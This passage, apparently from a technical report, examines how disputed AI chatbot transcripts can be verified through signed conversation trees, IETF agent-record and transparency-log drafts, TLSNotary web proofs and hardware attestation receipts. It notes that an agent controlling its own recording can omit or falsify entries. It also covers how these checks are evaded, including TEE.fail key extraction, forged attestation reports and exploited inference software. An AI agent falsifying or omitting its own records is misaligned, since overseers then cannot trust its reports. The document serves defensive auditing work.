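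A user's devices all use the same signing key, which they derive from her password and a secret that she transfers between devices, for example with a QR code. If she uses her phone and laptop at the same time, VCT keeps both sets of messages. If both sets continue the same conversation, it stores them as separate branches.

A dishonest server might leave out the laptop's messages when the phone synchronises and add them later. Suppose the phone synchronises at 10:00 and the latest signature it receives is from 9:40. If the server later sends a message from 9:50, the phone rejects it, because the server should have included it at 10:00.

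The devices also compare their signed account roots over an encrypted channel. If they have all synchronised and the roots still differ, the server has shown them different histories. A user with only one device can't make this comparison. Xing and colleagues regard two different roots, each with both signatures, as proof that outsiders can check. That seems too lenient toward the user, because an account's root changes with every message. She could present honest roots from Monday and Tuesday as evidence that the server showed different histories, and their procedure for outsiders would accept them. An outsider should first ask the provider for the updates that lead from one root to the other.

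VCT also lets her share part of a conversation. The server first proves to her device that the selected pairs belong to her signed account. It then puts them into a new hash chain, and both sides sign the last hash. Anyone who receives the excerpt can check it without contacting the server, even if she later deletes the original. The new chain contains no links to the pairs she left out, which protects her privacy, but the recipient can't tell that anything is missing. She could share the advice to stop the drug without the turn about her surgeon, and both signatures would still be valid. The provider must also sign when she creates the excerpt, and it might refuse if it is already in a dispute with her.

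### What VCT costs and what its proofs assume

Xing and colleagues tested a Python prototype on a laptop, repeating each measurement 50 times. The figures cover computation only, not the network, the storage or the model.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Adding, branching or deleting in a nearly empty account, with very short texts | About 0.3 milliseconds |
| The same in an account with 100 conversations | About 7 milliseconds |
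| The same with 20 conversations and 21 KB of text per pair | 8.5 to 9.1 milliseconds |
| Merging changes from several devices, with 20 conversations and 21 KB per pair | 58 milliseconds |
| Extra storage at 21 KB per pair | 0.9% of the text |
| Extra storage at 41 bytes per pair | 299% of the text |

Users wouldn't notice delays of this size. The 0.9% overhead depends on long messages, since each 21 KB pair consists of a question of about 4 KB, an answer of 16 KB and some information about attached files. The hashes and signatures took up 20,896 bytes regardless of text length, or about 190 bytes per pair. For a question and answer totaling 2 KB, the overhead would be nearer 10%, which is still small. The test also didn't cover years of use, during which old signatures would accumulate.

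The proofs rest on the usual assumptions that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash or forge a signature. They also require that each public key belongs to its supposed owner, that the woman's devices sign only after completing the checks, and that the devices eventually synchronise and compare roots. The assumption about when her devices sign is the weakest, because if the provider's own app holds her key, the provider could make it sign anything, and the second signature would add little.

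Xing and colleagues are also inconsistent about who might cheat. Their threat model allows both the user and the server to break the rules, but they list as a limitation that the analysis assumes "honest-but-curious participants", who follow the rules while trying to learn more than they should. A server that followed the rules would never show two histories, so they presumably meant the threat model. They exclude collusion between the parties and don't deal with stolen keys.

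### Agent records and outside logs

AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, create longer records than chats do. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for them at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A record lists messages, tool calls, their results, the model's reasoning where available, and events such as a change of permissions. It can also name the program that made the recording, which may not be the agent. Whoever produces the record then signs all of it.

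The drafters' first goal is to ensure that the record of a conversation matches what took place, and a slide for an IETF meeting included the promise of "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". The draft's security section contradicts that promise. Birkholz and colleagues warn there that nobody can detect changes made before signing, and that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. They add that a signer can claim that someone stole the key, or dispute the date, unless an independent party has evidence on both points.

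An outside log can supply some of that evidence. In the IETF's SCITT architecture (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), which grew out of efforts to track where software comes from, a company signs a statement and submits it to a separate transparency service. The service checks the statement against its rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof of inclusion like the three hashes above. The company can keep large or sensitive statements itself and register only a signed hash.

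At least two drafts apply this to AI agents. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) would have the agent's operator sign a record of each important action. The Agent Action Capsule, another draft submitted to the IETF, also covers actions that a safeguard blocked, so that auditors can see the safeguard working. In slides from July, the IETF (2026) reports a test in which the capsule's developers and a Microsoft engineer registered one signed statement with two independent logs, and both receipts passed verification. Someone would need the cooperation of both log operators to erase such an entry unnoticed.

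The slides also show how easily small differences cause trouble. One of seven teams learned "the hard way" that it had to hash the raw bytes of an identifier, not its hexadecimal form. Another presentation described a record that was correctly logged, while a separate check of the computer's state failed because the evidence wasn't fresh. The presenter advised against assuming that one successful check means related checks have also succeeded.

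By late 2026 the general tools were standards, but the parts specific to AI were still proposals:

| Document | Purpose | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCITT architecture (RFC 9943) | Registering signed statements with a log | Published by July 2026 |
| Receipts (RFC 9942) | Format for proofs from the log | Published 30 June 2026 |
| Hash envelope (RFC 9995) | Signing a hash while the data stay elsewhere | Published 13 July 2026 |
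| *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* | Format for agent records | Individual draft, second version dated 31 August |
| Emirdag's profile | Agent actions in a SCITT log | Individual draft from April, with an expiry date of 15 October |
| Agent Action Capsule | Agent actions and refusals in a SCITT log | Individual draft |

An individual draft is one that no IETF working group has adopted. It was also unclear which group would take on the drafts. The SCITT group discussed in July whether to wind down, take on a new mandate or simply keep a list of uses. Two days earlier, a group that standardises files of recorded conversations had considered including agent records. One participant asked whether the system prompt and the available tools belonged in them, but the minutes record no decision to adopt the work (IETF, 2026). Others hoped to form a new group, described in the IETF's *Agent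 Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Two of them, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), updated their own proposal, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, in September.

### Missing entries and false entries

If a provider registers its chats with an outside log but leaves out an answer about a blood thinner, the log will still pass every check, because it never contained that answer. Only something outside the log can reveal the omission. For example, the provider could number the answers in each account, so that a user who had answers 41 and 43 could ask about 42. But a provider that decided to hide an answer before numbering the next one could give the next one the same number.

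VCT makes it difficult to remove an entry later, but the server can still avoid creating one. It might display the answer, report an error and never send a new root. VCT stores a question only when the server successfully returns an answer, so the exchange would leave no trace in the account. If the woman's device noted that the root never arrived, that note would prove as little as one about a missing seal.

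A log, like a timestamp, also preserves a false entry as carefully as a true one.

Who wrote the entry therefore matters more than how the log stores it. The dangerous advice appearing in the provider's log is strong evidence, because the provider had no reason to invent it. The same entry in a log that the woman controls is much weaker evidence. Safe advice in the provider's log is also weak evidence, unless an outside log received the entry on 3 March, well before the stroke. Even then, the provider's software could have flagged the answer as dangerous within seconds and logged a safe one instead.

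Keeping two separate logs would help more than improving one. If the provider and an independent app on the woman's computer each registered a hash of the answer in its own log when it arrived, any mismatch would be on record from that evening. The mismatch wouldn't show who was lying, but the provider couldn't later say that it first heard of the chat when she sought damages.

### Deletion and what hashes reveal

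An append-only log is hard to reconcile with the right to have personal data erased, which European law grants in many situations. But the EU's AI Act will also require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping agent records for at least 12. They suggest storing personal data apart from the audit trail and deleting it when the required period ends, while keeping hashes that can still support verification. IETF slides on a related proposal describe removing a single entry with personal data and keeping the rest of the record.

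VCT applies the same idea to deleted conversations, but the hash that remains can still do harm. If a thief copied the woman's chat in April and she deleted it in May, the thief could hash the copy and compare it with the old root. A match would prove that the stolen text was genuine. Someone without a copy could also guess a short, predictable message and check the guess against the root.

A secret nonce in each entry, kept on the woman's phone, would prevent both, and she could destroy it when she deleted the chat. VCT includes a nonce in its model settings, but Xing and colleagues use it to help reproduce the model's output, not to hide the text, and they left it out of their tests.

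A log that holds only well-protected hashes still reveals how many entries arrived and when. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the label on their signed records shows the session's identifier, the company behind the agent and the start time, even when the record itself is encrypted. Someone who sees the same record in two places can also match the signatures. If a health app logged a separate entry for every chat, the log's operator would see which sessions took place at three in the morning, and a reused identifier could link them to one person.

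The app could hide this pattern by putting a whole day's chats into one Merkle tree and registering only the root. The log's operator would then learn only that the app was used that day. But the woman would need the hashes that connect her chat to the root, and the app would have to give them to her before any dispute.

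## Notarised web sessions

In a web proof, a witness takes part in the user's connection to the provider's website and signs a statement about what the server sent. Unlike provider signatures, web proofs don't need the provider's cooperation.

### Why a saved session proves nothing to others

Chatbot conversations travel over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the "s" in "https". When the woman with the blood thinner opens the chatbot's page, the server presents its certificate and signs its part of a key exchange, so her browser can confirm that it has reached the right site. The browser and server use the exchange to work out the same secret keys, with which they encrypt each message and add a checksum that reveals any change in transit.

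The server never signs the messages themselves. Anyone with the keys can compute a valid checksum, and her computer has them. As TLSNotary's *FAQ* explains, a user can therefore change the data afterwards and compute a matching checksum. The woman could save the whole session, replace "keep taking" with "stop taking", and produce a file that passes every check. Her browser can rely on the checksum because it didn't write the message itself, but a newspaper can't verify that. Outsiders can rely on DKIM signatures on email because the recipient doesn't have the signing key.

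TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares a session that a user ran alone to a screenshot, and adds that no cryptography applied afterwards can fix it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a proposal for holding AI agents accountable, seems to overlook this. The agent records its own session with a server such as OpenAI's, then makes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the session was valid and that the answer contained certain data, without revealing the underlying data. But whoever runs the agent has the session keys, and could have invented the answer before making the proof.

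### How TLSNotary adds a witness

The best-known web proof system is TLSNotary. According to TLSNotary (2025), the idea came from an April 2013 post on a Bitcoin forum, as a way to prove that a bank transfer had taken place. A research lab of the Ethereum Foundation now develops it as free software. TLSNotary's *Introduction* says that the lab rebuilt it in 2022 and that older versions had a security vulnerability.

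The witness, or notary, is a program on somebody else's computer. It contributes half of the secret from which the session keys come. In an ordinary key exchange, each side multiplies a public point G on an elliptic curve by its own secret number, which nobody can feasibly work out from the result. With a notary, the calculation becomes:

```
user's secret: a      notary's secret: b      server's secret: s

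user and notary send the server:   (a + b)·G
server sends back:                 S = s·G

server computes:   s·(a + b)·G
user computes:     a·S
notary computes:   b·S

a·S + b·S = s·(a + b)·G
```

The server has the whole shared secret, while the user and the notary have one part each. The user and the notary use garbled circuits to encrypt and decrypt messages without combining their parts. One side writes the calculation as a network of logic gates, replaces every 0 and 1 with a random label, and encrypts each gate's table of results. The other side can decrypt only the rows that apply to the actual inputs, so it can finish the calculation without learning the first side's secrets. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) explains garbled circuits in detail.

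The session then proceeds as follows:

1. The woman and the notary jointly encrypt her question, and she sends it to the server. The notary can't read it.
2. The server sends its encrypted answer. The notary is still withholding its share of the keys, so she can't compute a valid checksum for an answer of her own (TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase*).
3. She commits to the messages, and the notary signs the commitments along with one to the server's identity.
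4. Later she gives a newspaper the signed statement and the parts of the conversation she wants to reveal. The newspaper checks the notary's signature, the server's certificate, and whether the revealed text matches the commitments.

The notary learns the time of the session, the length of the messages, the number of round trips and the type of encryption, but not the text or even which website she was using. The connection looks like any other to the server, although its timing might reveal that it is being notarised.

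TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster variant, in which the notary relays and records the encrypted traffic while the user holds all the keys. She can't change the recording, but she might claim that it decrypts to something else under different keys, so she must prove in zero knowledge that her keys came from this connection. The weak point is the network between the notary and the server. If she controlled it, she could use her keys to insert a false answer before it reached the notary.

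TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compares the two variants on simulated networks, with a question of 1 KB and an answer of 2 KB:

| Connection | Joint keys | Proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

The joint-key version is slow mainly because the user must first upload about 30 MB of garbled circuits, some 10,000 times the size of the conversation. This takes about 52 seconds on a connection that uploads 5 megabits a second. Longer answers add time in both versions unless the user reveals every byte of the answer (TLSNotary, *The full-reveal fast path*, 2026). TLSNotary announced its first beta release on 14 November 2026.

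### Tests on AI services

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed test on AI services. It addresses the risk that one kind of go-between, the company running an AI agent, could alter what the model said.

In this design, each agent has an identity document that lists the model, its API address, the notary's public key, and hashes of the programs that build the requests and read the answers. A hash of the whole document serves as the agent's name. The recipient of an answer checks the notary's signature, then checks that the request and answer fit the listed programs. If a health app worked this way, the woman could check that it had passed on the model's answer unaltered.

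Grigor and colleagues sent questions of 500 bytes to five models and received answers of 1 KB.

| Model | Direct call | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

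The reported slowdown of typically less than threefold holds for the first message, but by the 32nd the delay was 1.9 to 7.9 times that of a single direct call. The delay grows because each request repeats the whole conversation, so there is more data to notarise each time. The model's size hardly matters, since notarising added about 0.6 seconds to the first message for the smaller Mistral model and 0.7 for the larger one.

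These times also depend on preparing the next connection while the model is still answering. With one long connection, the system handled only six messages and took 9.8 seconds to set up, compared with 1.5 seconds for the improved design.

Grigor and colleagues give the notaries' limits but not the total traffic. A public notary accepted 4 KB of upload and 16 KB of download per session, so a conversation like the one in the test would exceed its upload limit at the fourth message. Their own notary allowed 64 KB each way, enough for about 43 messages.

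The GPT-4o test went through RedPill, a company that passes requests on to other companies' models. A notarised session with RedPill's server shows what RedPill sent, not what OpenAI sent. Similarly, if the woman notarised a session with a health app instead of the provider, it would show only what the app sent.

Services for ordinary chat users have been slower to appear. Reclaim Protocol, which sells web proofs to app developers, has a ready-made one for ChatGPT accounts that covers the user's email address and saved memories but not conversations.

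### Reopening an old chat

The woman's session on 3 March had no notary, and she can't add one afterwards. But if she reopens the chat in May with a notary taking part, the provider's server sends the stored text again, and she gets evidence that the server presented this conversation in May. The provider could then no longer say that she had typed the transcript herself, though it could still say that its database was wrong.

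Unlike a timestamp or a signature that expires, this doesn't require her to foresee the dispute, but she has to act before the provider deletes the chat. The notary's signature confirms only the May date, though the provider can hardly object to the March date if that date comes from its own records. Notarising a shared link would also work, and the evidence would survive if someone later changed or removed the page.

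A thief who gets into her account can do the same. He could open years of old chats with a notary present and prove to strangers that they were real. A provider that leaves its answers unsigned to protect users' privacy doesn't prevent this.

### Choosing a notary

The notary software is free, so the woman could run a copy on a second laptop and sign a session that never took place. An independent notary could also conspire with her. Outsiders who check the signature can't detect either trick, so they have to rely on the notary's reputation.

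The best arrangement for a newspaper is for its reporter to act as the witness, running the notary's side of the session while the woman opens the chat on her own computer. The reporter then doesn't have to trust an outside notary, though the newspaper's readers have to trust the reporter.

People who can't be present can ask for statements from several independent notaries, so that a cheat would have to corrupt most of them. According to TLSNotary, splitting one notary's job among several parties is not yet practical, so each notary needs a separate session. This works for a bank balance, which stays the same between sessions. A chatbot asked the same question in three sessions will probably give three different answers, so several notaries can help only if the user reopens a stored chat.

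Someone who stole a notary's signing key could forge sessions, as with a provider's key. Grigor and colleagues list this among the limits of their design and suggest splitting the notary's role among several parties or running the notary on trusted hardware, which isolates a program from the computer's owner. In their test, the hardware raised the total time for 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds.

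The payment app Peer replaced web proofs with trusted hardware, which cut its waiting time from about thirty seconds to less than one. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) objects that users' privacy now depends on the chip and its maker instead of on mathematics. TLSNotary admits that it is not neutral, but the objection is sound, and for a medical chat it would matter more than a thirty-second wait.

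### Redactions, page formats and blocked connections

Users need to hide some of the data because each request contains a login token or secret API key that would let a reader into the account. But the woman could also hide "if your surgeon agrees" at the end of the answer. A careful newspaper would ask her to reveal the whole answer and everything in the request except the token or key.

A proof needs to show who wrote a message as well as what it says. When the server sends a stored chat, the data include the woman's own messages as well as the model's. Suppose she once typed "Stop taking warfarin today". She could reveal that sentence, hide the label that marks it as hers, and truthfully present it as text the provider's server sent, even though the model didn't write it. Software that checks proofs can require the label, but IPTF, an Ethereum Foundation group that works on privacy for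 institutions, warns that such software breaks when a page or API changes its format.

TLSNotary also works only with TLS 1.2, the older of the two versions in common use. As of May 2026, the lab's roadmap listed support for TLS 1.3 as paused (PSE's *TLSNotary*). If a chat service stopped accepting TLS 1.2, its users could no longer notarise their sessions with TLSNotary. Brave's *Commitments and zero-knowledge attestations over TLS 1.3* describes DiStefano, a prototype that works with the newer version.

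A provider could also block the method on purpose. In the proxy variant the server sees the notary's internet address, and many sites refuse connections from data centres to keep out bots. Joint keys avoid this because the woman's own computer connects to the server. The provider's terms of service might still forbid automated access in words broad enough to cover notarising software, so she could lose the account that holds her evidence. She would also have to trust the software, since TLSNotary's browser extension asks for permission to "read and change all your data on all websites" (TLSNotary).

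A notary can attest only to what passes between the user and the server, so the proof, like a provider's signature, can't show which model ran or what hidden context it received. But ChatGPT shows users their saved memories, so the woman could notarise that page along with the chat. If the page listed her February remark about the operation, she would have evidence of why the chatbot told her to stop.

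## Attestation by trusted hardware

A provider's signature or a notary's statement can show what left the provider's server, but not what happened inside it. Some processors can supply evidence about the inside. They contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), which encrypts a program's memory and prevents the machine's owner from reading or changing it while the program runs. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement of which software it loaded. Companies mostly buy this technology so they can use a cloud company's computers without exposing their data. For a disputed transcript, the useful part is the attestation, because it can link an answer to a particular program and sometimes to a particular model.

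Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the technology as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. In the blood-thinner case, the provider or its cloud company would run the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel would secure it, and the data would belong to the woman. She would no longer have to take the provider's word for what its server did, but she would have to trust the manufacturer.

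### From the chip to the answer

A chain of signatures connects the chip to a single answer:

```
chip maker's root key  signs  the chip's certificate
chip's key             signs  report  = measurement + hash of K + nonce
K                      signs  receipt = H(request) + H(answer) + other details
```

The software creates the key pair K inside the TEE at startup, and the private key never leaves the TEE. A newspaper that wants to rely on the receipt has to check every line.

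The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor and certifies the matching public key, so a program that imitates a TEE can't sign a valid report. The newspaper checks the certificate against the manufacturer's root key. It should also reject a chip that lacks current security updates or runs in debug mode, which lets the owner see inside the TEE. Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own report. Intel recommends checking both reports together, because the GPU's protection relies on the main processor's.

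The measurement is a hash of the software, which the chip computes as the software loads. It is of little use to the newspaper without the expected value. With a reproducible build, the provider publishes its source code and build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets the same bytes and therefore the same measurement. Experts can then read the code and confirm that the server runs it. Without a reproducible build, a matching measurement shows only that the server runs the same unknown program as before. *Remote Attestation*, from Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells an encrypted service, says the company publishes the expected measurements as signed releases. For one type of chip, the customer's software also checks that a public transparency log lists each release, which makes it harder to secretly give one customer a different version.

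The attestation report also has to cover the signing key K. On Intel's chips, the report has 64 bytes of free space, which the software can fill with a hash of data that includes the public half of K. The newspaper can then recompute the hash using the public key that verifies the receipt, and check that it matches the one in the report. Without this check, a forger could present a genuine report alongside a receipt he had signed with a key from his own laptop.

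The nonce is a random number that the woman's software picks and sends before the chat, and the report must contain it. Otherwise the provider could replace its software in February and keep sending the report from January.

The newspaper then hashes the request and answer the woman saved, compares the results with the receipt, and checks the signature with K, much as it would for an AEX signature.

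### How much of a receipt anyone can confirm

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a standard format for such receipts. It is an individual draft at the IETF and expires in January 2027. The software in the TEE fills in 16 required fields and signs them, but Tsyrulnikov stresses that the signature proves only that the software asserted their contents. Outsiders can confirm some fields and not others:

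| Field | How an outsider can confirm it |
| --- | --- |
| Hashes of the request and answer | Recompute them from the exact bytes |
| Hash of the model's files | Compare it with a known good hash |
| Measurement | Compare it with the hardware report |
| Nonce (optional) | Only the party that chose it can tell whether it is fresh |
| Model's name, version and issuer | No independent check |
| Time | No independent check |

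On Amazon's platform, one of the two that the draft supports, the TEE gets the time from the surrounding machine, so whoever runs that machine could change the date. The woman would therefore still want a trusted timestamp on 3 March.

The model hash identifies a set of files but doesn't prove that the software loaded them. To prove that, someone has to read the measured code and confirm that it loads the same files it hashes. Even then, software often compresses a model's weights to run it faster, so the computation can differ from the one specified in the files.

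The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes the ideal certificate as one showing that a given program produced a given output from a given input. An AIR receipt shows this only if the program hashes the model's actual input and output. The software could send the question to the model, discard the reply and sign some other text, and both hashes would still match what the woman received.

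The receipt contains only a hash of the hardware report, which keeps the receipt under a kilobyte. The woman has to save the report as well, or the newspaper can't trace K back to a chip. The software usually requests the report once, when it starts, so the report ties K to the measured software but doesn't show when the software produced a particular answer.

Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, wrote demonstration code and tested it on three platforms in February. The code completes the whole chain only on Amazon's platform. On the two Intel-based platforms, it uses one report for the software and another for the key, so Tsyrulnikov treats those receipts as ordinary signed logs. One of the Intel-based tests used a machine with a protected Nvidia GPU, but the receipt covered only the main processor.

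### Receipts from Phala and NEAR AI

At least two companies already sell access to openly available models with signed evidence for each answer. Phala runs a gateway, a program in a TEE that receives each question and passes it to the machine where the model runs. Its documentation sets out four checks:

1. Before sending anything, the user's software requests a report with a fresh nonce, and checks the chip's signature, the gateway's keys and the measured software.
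2. It connects only to a server that holds one of the keys in the report.
3. After the answer arrives, it checks the receipt's signature and compares the hashes with the exact bytes it sent and received.
4. It examines the evidence for the upstream session, the gateway's connection to the machine with the model.

The last check is the least certain, because the quality of the evidence depends on who runs that machine. Phala attests its own gateway, but it warns that a successful check doesn't mean every upstream provider proves which GPU it used, where the model's weights came from, or that it ran the same software as the others. The gateway refuses to forward a question if its own check of the upstream machine fails. But Phala notes that a receipt entry about that check is only the gateway's assertion, and that users have to verify the session's evidence themselves. It also advises them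 to get the list of approved software from an independent source, not from the software's own labels.

An ordinary program can use the service without making any of these checks. Someone who wants evidence has to install Phala's checking software and save the raw traffic. For a streamed answer, the hash covers all the pieces in order, including the formatting between them, so text copied from the screen won't match. Only the account that sent the question can fetch the receipt, so the newspaper would have to get it from the woman.

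NEAR AI has a similar system. According to a copy of its guide on skills.cat, the user requests Intel and Nvidia evidence with a 32-byte nonce, then fetches a signature for each chat and compares its signer with the key in the evidence. Signatures remain available after the chat, so a patient who had saved the exact request and answer could fetch the signature weeks later. But she would be wise to fetch, on the day of the chat, the evidence that links the signer to the hardware.

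NEAR AI (2026) also objects that in most services of this kind, the company that runs the machine also checks the machine's evidence, so customers still have to trust the company. Since August, Intel has checked the evidence from NEAR AI's machines and signed the result. A judge would probably give more weight to Intel's signature than to NEAR AI's, but Intel confirms that the TEE is genuine and unmodified, not that a good model is running in it.

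*Is private inference real yet?*, a website that tests these services daily, shows how incomplete the evidence can be. In its May 2026 snapshot, four NEAR AI models passed the tests of the nonce, Intel report, GPU and signing key but failed the test of the machine behind the gateway, because the gateway accepted any up-to-date Intel TEE, whatever software ran in it. The models that Phala itself ran for the reseller RedPill used a developer version of the operating system, which allowed the operator to log in remotely. Remote login defeats much of the purpose of a TEE, although outsiders could discover this access from the attestation.

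The site also records a successful check. On 5 May, a user's program requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI but got an answer from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The program caught the switch by comparing the model name in the evidence with the one it had requested. A user who looked only at the text could easily have missed it.

### What the makers of closed models offer

The woman probably used a chatbot from one of the large companies, and none of them appears to give users a hardware receipt that outsiders can check. OpenAI comes closest among the largest. On 25 November 2026 it announced that it was testing Private Inference, which keeps data encrypted except inside attested hardware, with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outsiders can verify the hardware's security, but mentions no receipt for individual answers.

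Apple, Google and Meta were running private AI services of this type by December 2025, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. *OpenPcc* (2026) proposes an open alternative and describes the assurances of Google's service as difficult to verify. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design paper on confidential inference in 2025.

Cohere includes an attestation certificate with every answer. Its documentation describes the certificate as proof of the approved policy, the processor, the GPU and the software, but doesn't mention a hash of the question or the answer. If the certificate contains no such hash, a customer could use it to show that a genuine protected machine existed, but not what the model wrote. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to release all the software that serves the model so that auditors can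 confirm it doesn't log or leak data.

The gap exists because these companies sell secrecy. A bank that wants to hide its documents from OpenAI needs to check the server before sending them, but it doesn't need to convince a third party, such as a newspaper, afterwards.

Secrecy also changes who can resolve a dispute. If a provider really can't read its customers' chats, it has no copy of its own with which to confirm or refute a transcript, and it could truthfully answer every complaint by saying that it doesn't know. The woman's receipt would then be the best evidence available, and if she had none, nobody could settle the question.

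### What it costs to run a model this way

Speed is no longer a good reason to avoid TEEs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of the same models on one computer with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with the protection switched on and off.

| Work | Speed lost to the protection |
| --- | --- |
| Answering on one GPU, adjusted software | Under 1% |
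| Answering on four GPUs, adjusted software | About 1.5% |
| Answering on eight GPUs, adjusted software | About 3% |
| Answering on one GPU, standard software | About 35 to 39% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The delay comes from encrypting the traffic to and between GPUs, while the GPU's arithmetic is as fast as it is without protection. Starting one task on the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a simulated model, each step required about 181 tasks and took 2.4 times as long with protection. When the program bundled all the tasks into one package, the slowdown fell to 4%.

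Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they publish their settings and include the bad results. They didn't measure how long attestation takes, and they assumed the hardware was secure. The receipt itself should add little, since hashing and signing a chat takes about a millisecond. A provider that already runs its models in TEEs could therefore offer receipts with almost no extra overhead.

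### Faults in attested software

Cohere acknowledges that the code in the TEE "still has to be trustworthy". A measurement identifies a program exactly but doesn't show whether it contains mistakes, and two incidents in November 2026 showed how much that matters.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two intrusions. Intruders got into a Phala server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the TEE worked as intended, but an attacker exploited a flaw in the software inside it and ran malicious code there between 6 and 8 November. A receipt from a server in that state could be useless as evidence, because an intruder who controls the program that runs the model can decide what text the signing program receives. The software's startup measurement would be unchanged.

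Few people check this software thoroughly. Miller knows of one professional audit, from 2025, of a component that both companies use. Volunteers do most of the other checking. One group had been reviewing NEAR AI's software since July. In August it noticed that a sensitive function had no password, but it missed the two steps that the attacker combined. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, missed a different flaw in the encryption offered by Venice, a reseller.

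To assess an old transcript, the newspaper therefore has to find out what people have since learned about the software that ran on 3 March. A flaw discovered in November gives the provider grounds to dispute the transcript, even though it doesn't show that anyone exploited the flaw in March.

### System prompts, filters and the user's side

Attestation can reveal some of the hidden context that a provider's signature leaves out. If the system prompt is part of the measured software, any change to it changes the measurement. If Grok had run this way in May 2025, outsiders could have seen that something changed at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, but they couldn't have seen what changed unless xAI published the prompt. But a server may load its prompt from a database after the measurement, in which case the attestation report doesn't cover the prompt. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a later version of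 AIR could contain separate hashes for the user's input, the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool results. Those hashes would again be reliable only if the software recorded them correctly, and a checker would need the originals to compare.

Developers of AI agents can also run a safety filter in a TEE and give users a signed proof that it handled a particular response, a technique called proof-of-guardrail. In the blood-thinner case, such a proof could show that the provider's medical filter had examined the answer, but not that the filter was effective. If the dangerous advice passed through the filter, the proof would hurt the provider more than it helped.

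*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside TEEs, so that users can later verify that they are talking to a model that passed. A prototype ran standard tests on Llama-3.1, an openly available model. This would also help a newspaper measuring how often a chatbot gives bad advice. If the newspaper's test in May and the woman's chat in March came with the same software measurement and model hash, the provider could no longer object that the newspaper had tested a different model.

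None of this extends to the woman's own computer. The receipt covers the request that reached the TEE, whoever wrote it, so a forger could include invented earlier answers labelled as the model's. She could also discard 199 receipts and keep the one she liked. AIR numbers the receipts from each session, but Tsyrulnikov warns that the numbering restarts whenever the software does and that a missing number proves nothing.

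Attestation also doesn't prove by itself that an answer came from the provider. The chip's certificate identifies the manufacturer, not the machine's owner. If the provider's software and model are both public, anyone can run them on a rented server with a TEE and get a genuine report with the same measurement. The woman could do this with her own system prompt if the measurement didn't cover the prompt, and the provider could rightly object that it never sent the answer. The issuer's name in an AIR receipt wouldn't prove who ran the server, because the operator chooses that text. The newspaper needs separate evidence that K belongs to the provider, such as an ordinary provider signature on the same answer.

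A receipt can also harm the woman's privacy. Someone could guess the text behind its plain hashes and test the guess, so Tsyrulnikov suggests adding a secret random value before hashing. Only people who have that value can then check the receipt. All receipts from one machine also carry signatures from the same key, so an observer can link them.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can bypass the protection. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a small device placed between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. The parts cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, which the newest Intel and AMD servers use, whereas two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on the older DDR4.

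On an informational website quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the researchers wrote that they had in some cases extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. An attacker with such a key can sign a report with any measurement, even for software that isn't running or isn't in a TEE. According to Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs*, the team forged valid reports this way. SecurityWeek explains that the forged reports also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which the device never touched, because the GPUs' protection builds on the main processor's TEE.

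SC Media reported at the time that both chip makers had published advisories but neither intended to issue a fix. Intel (2025) stated that TEE.fail did not change its position that its protection is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. That position is defensible for the usual customer, who fears hackers and curious employees but expects the cloud company to keep its buildings secure. In a dispute over a transcript, however, the party with physical access to the hardware is often the provider, whose honesty is in question.

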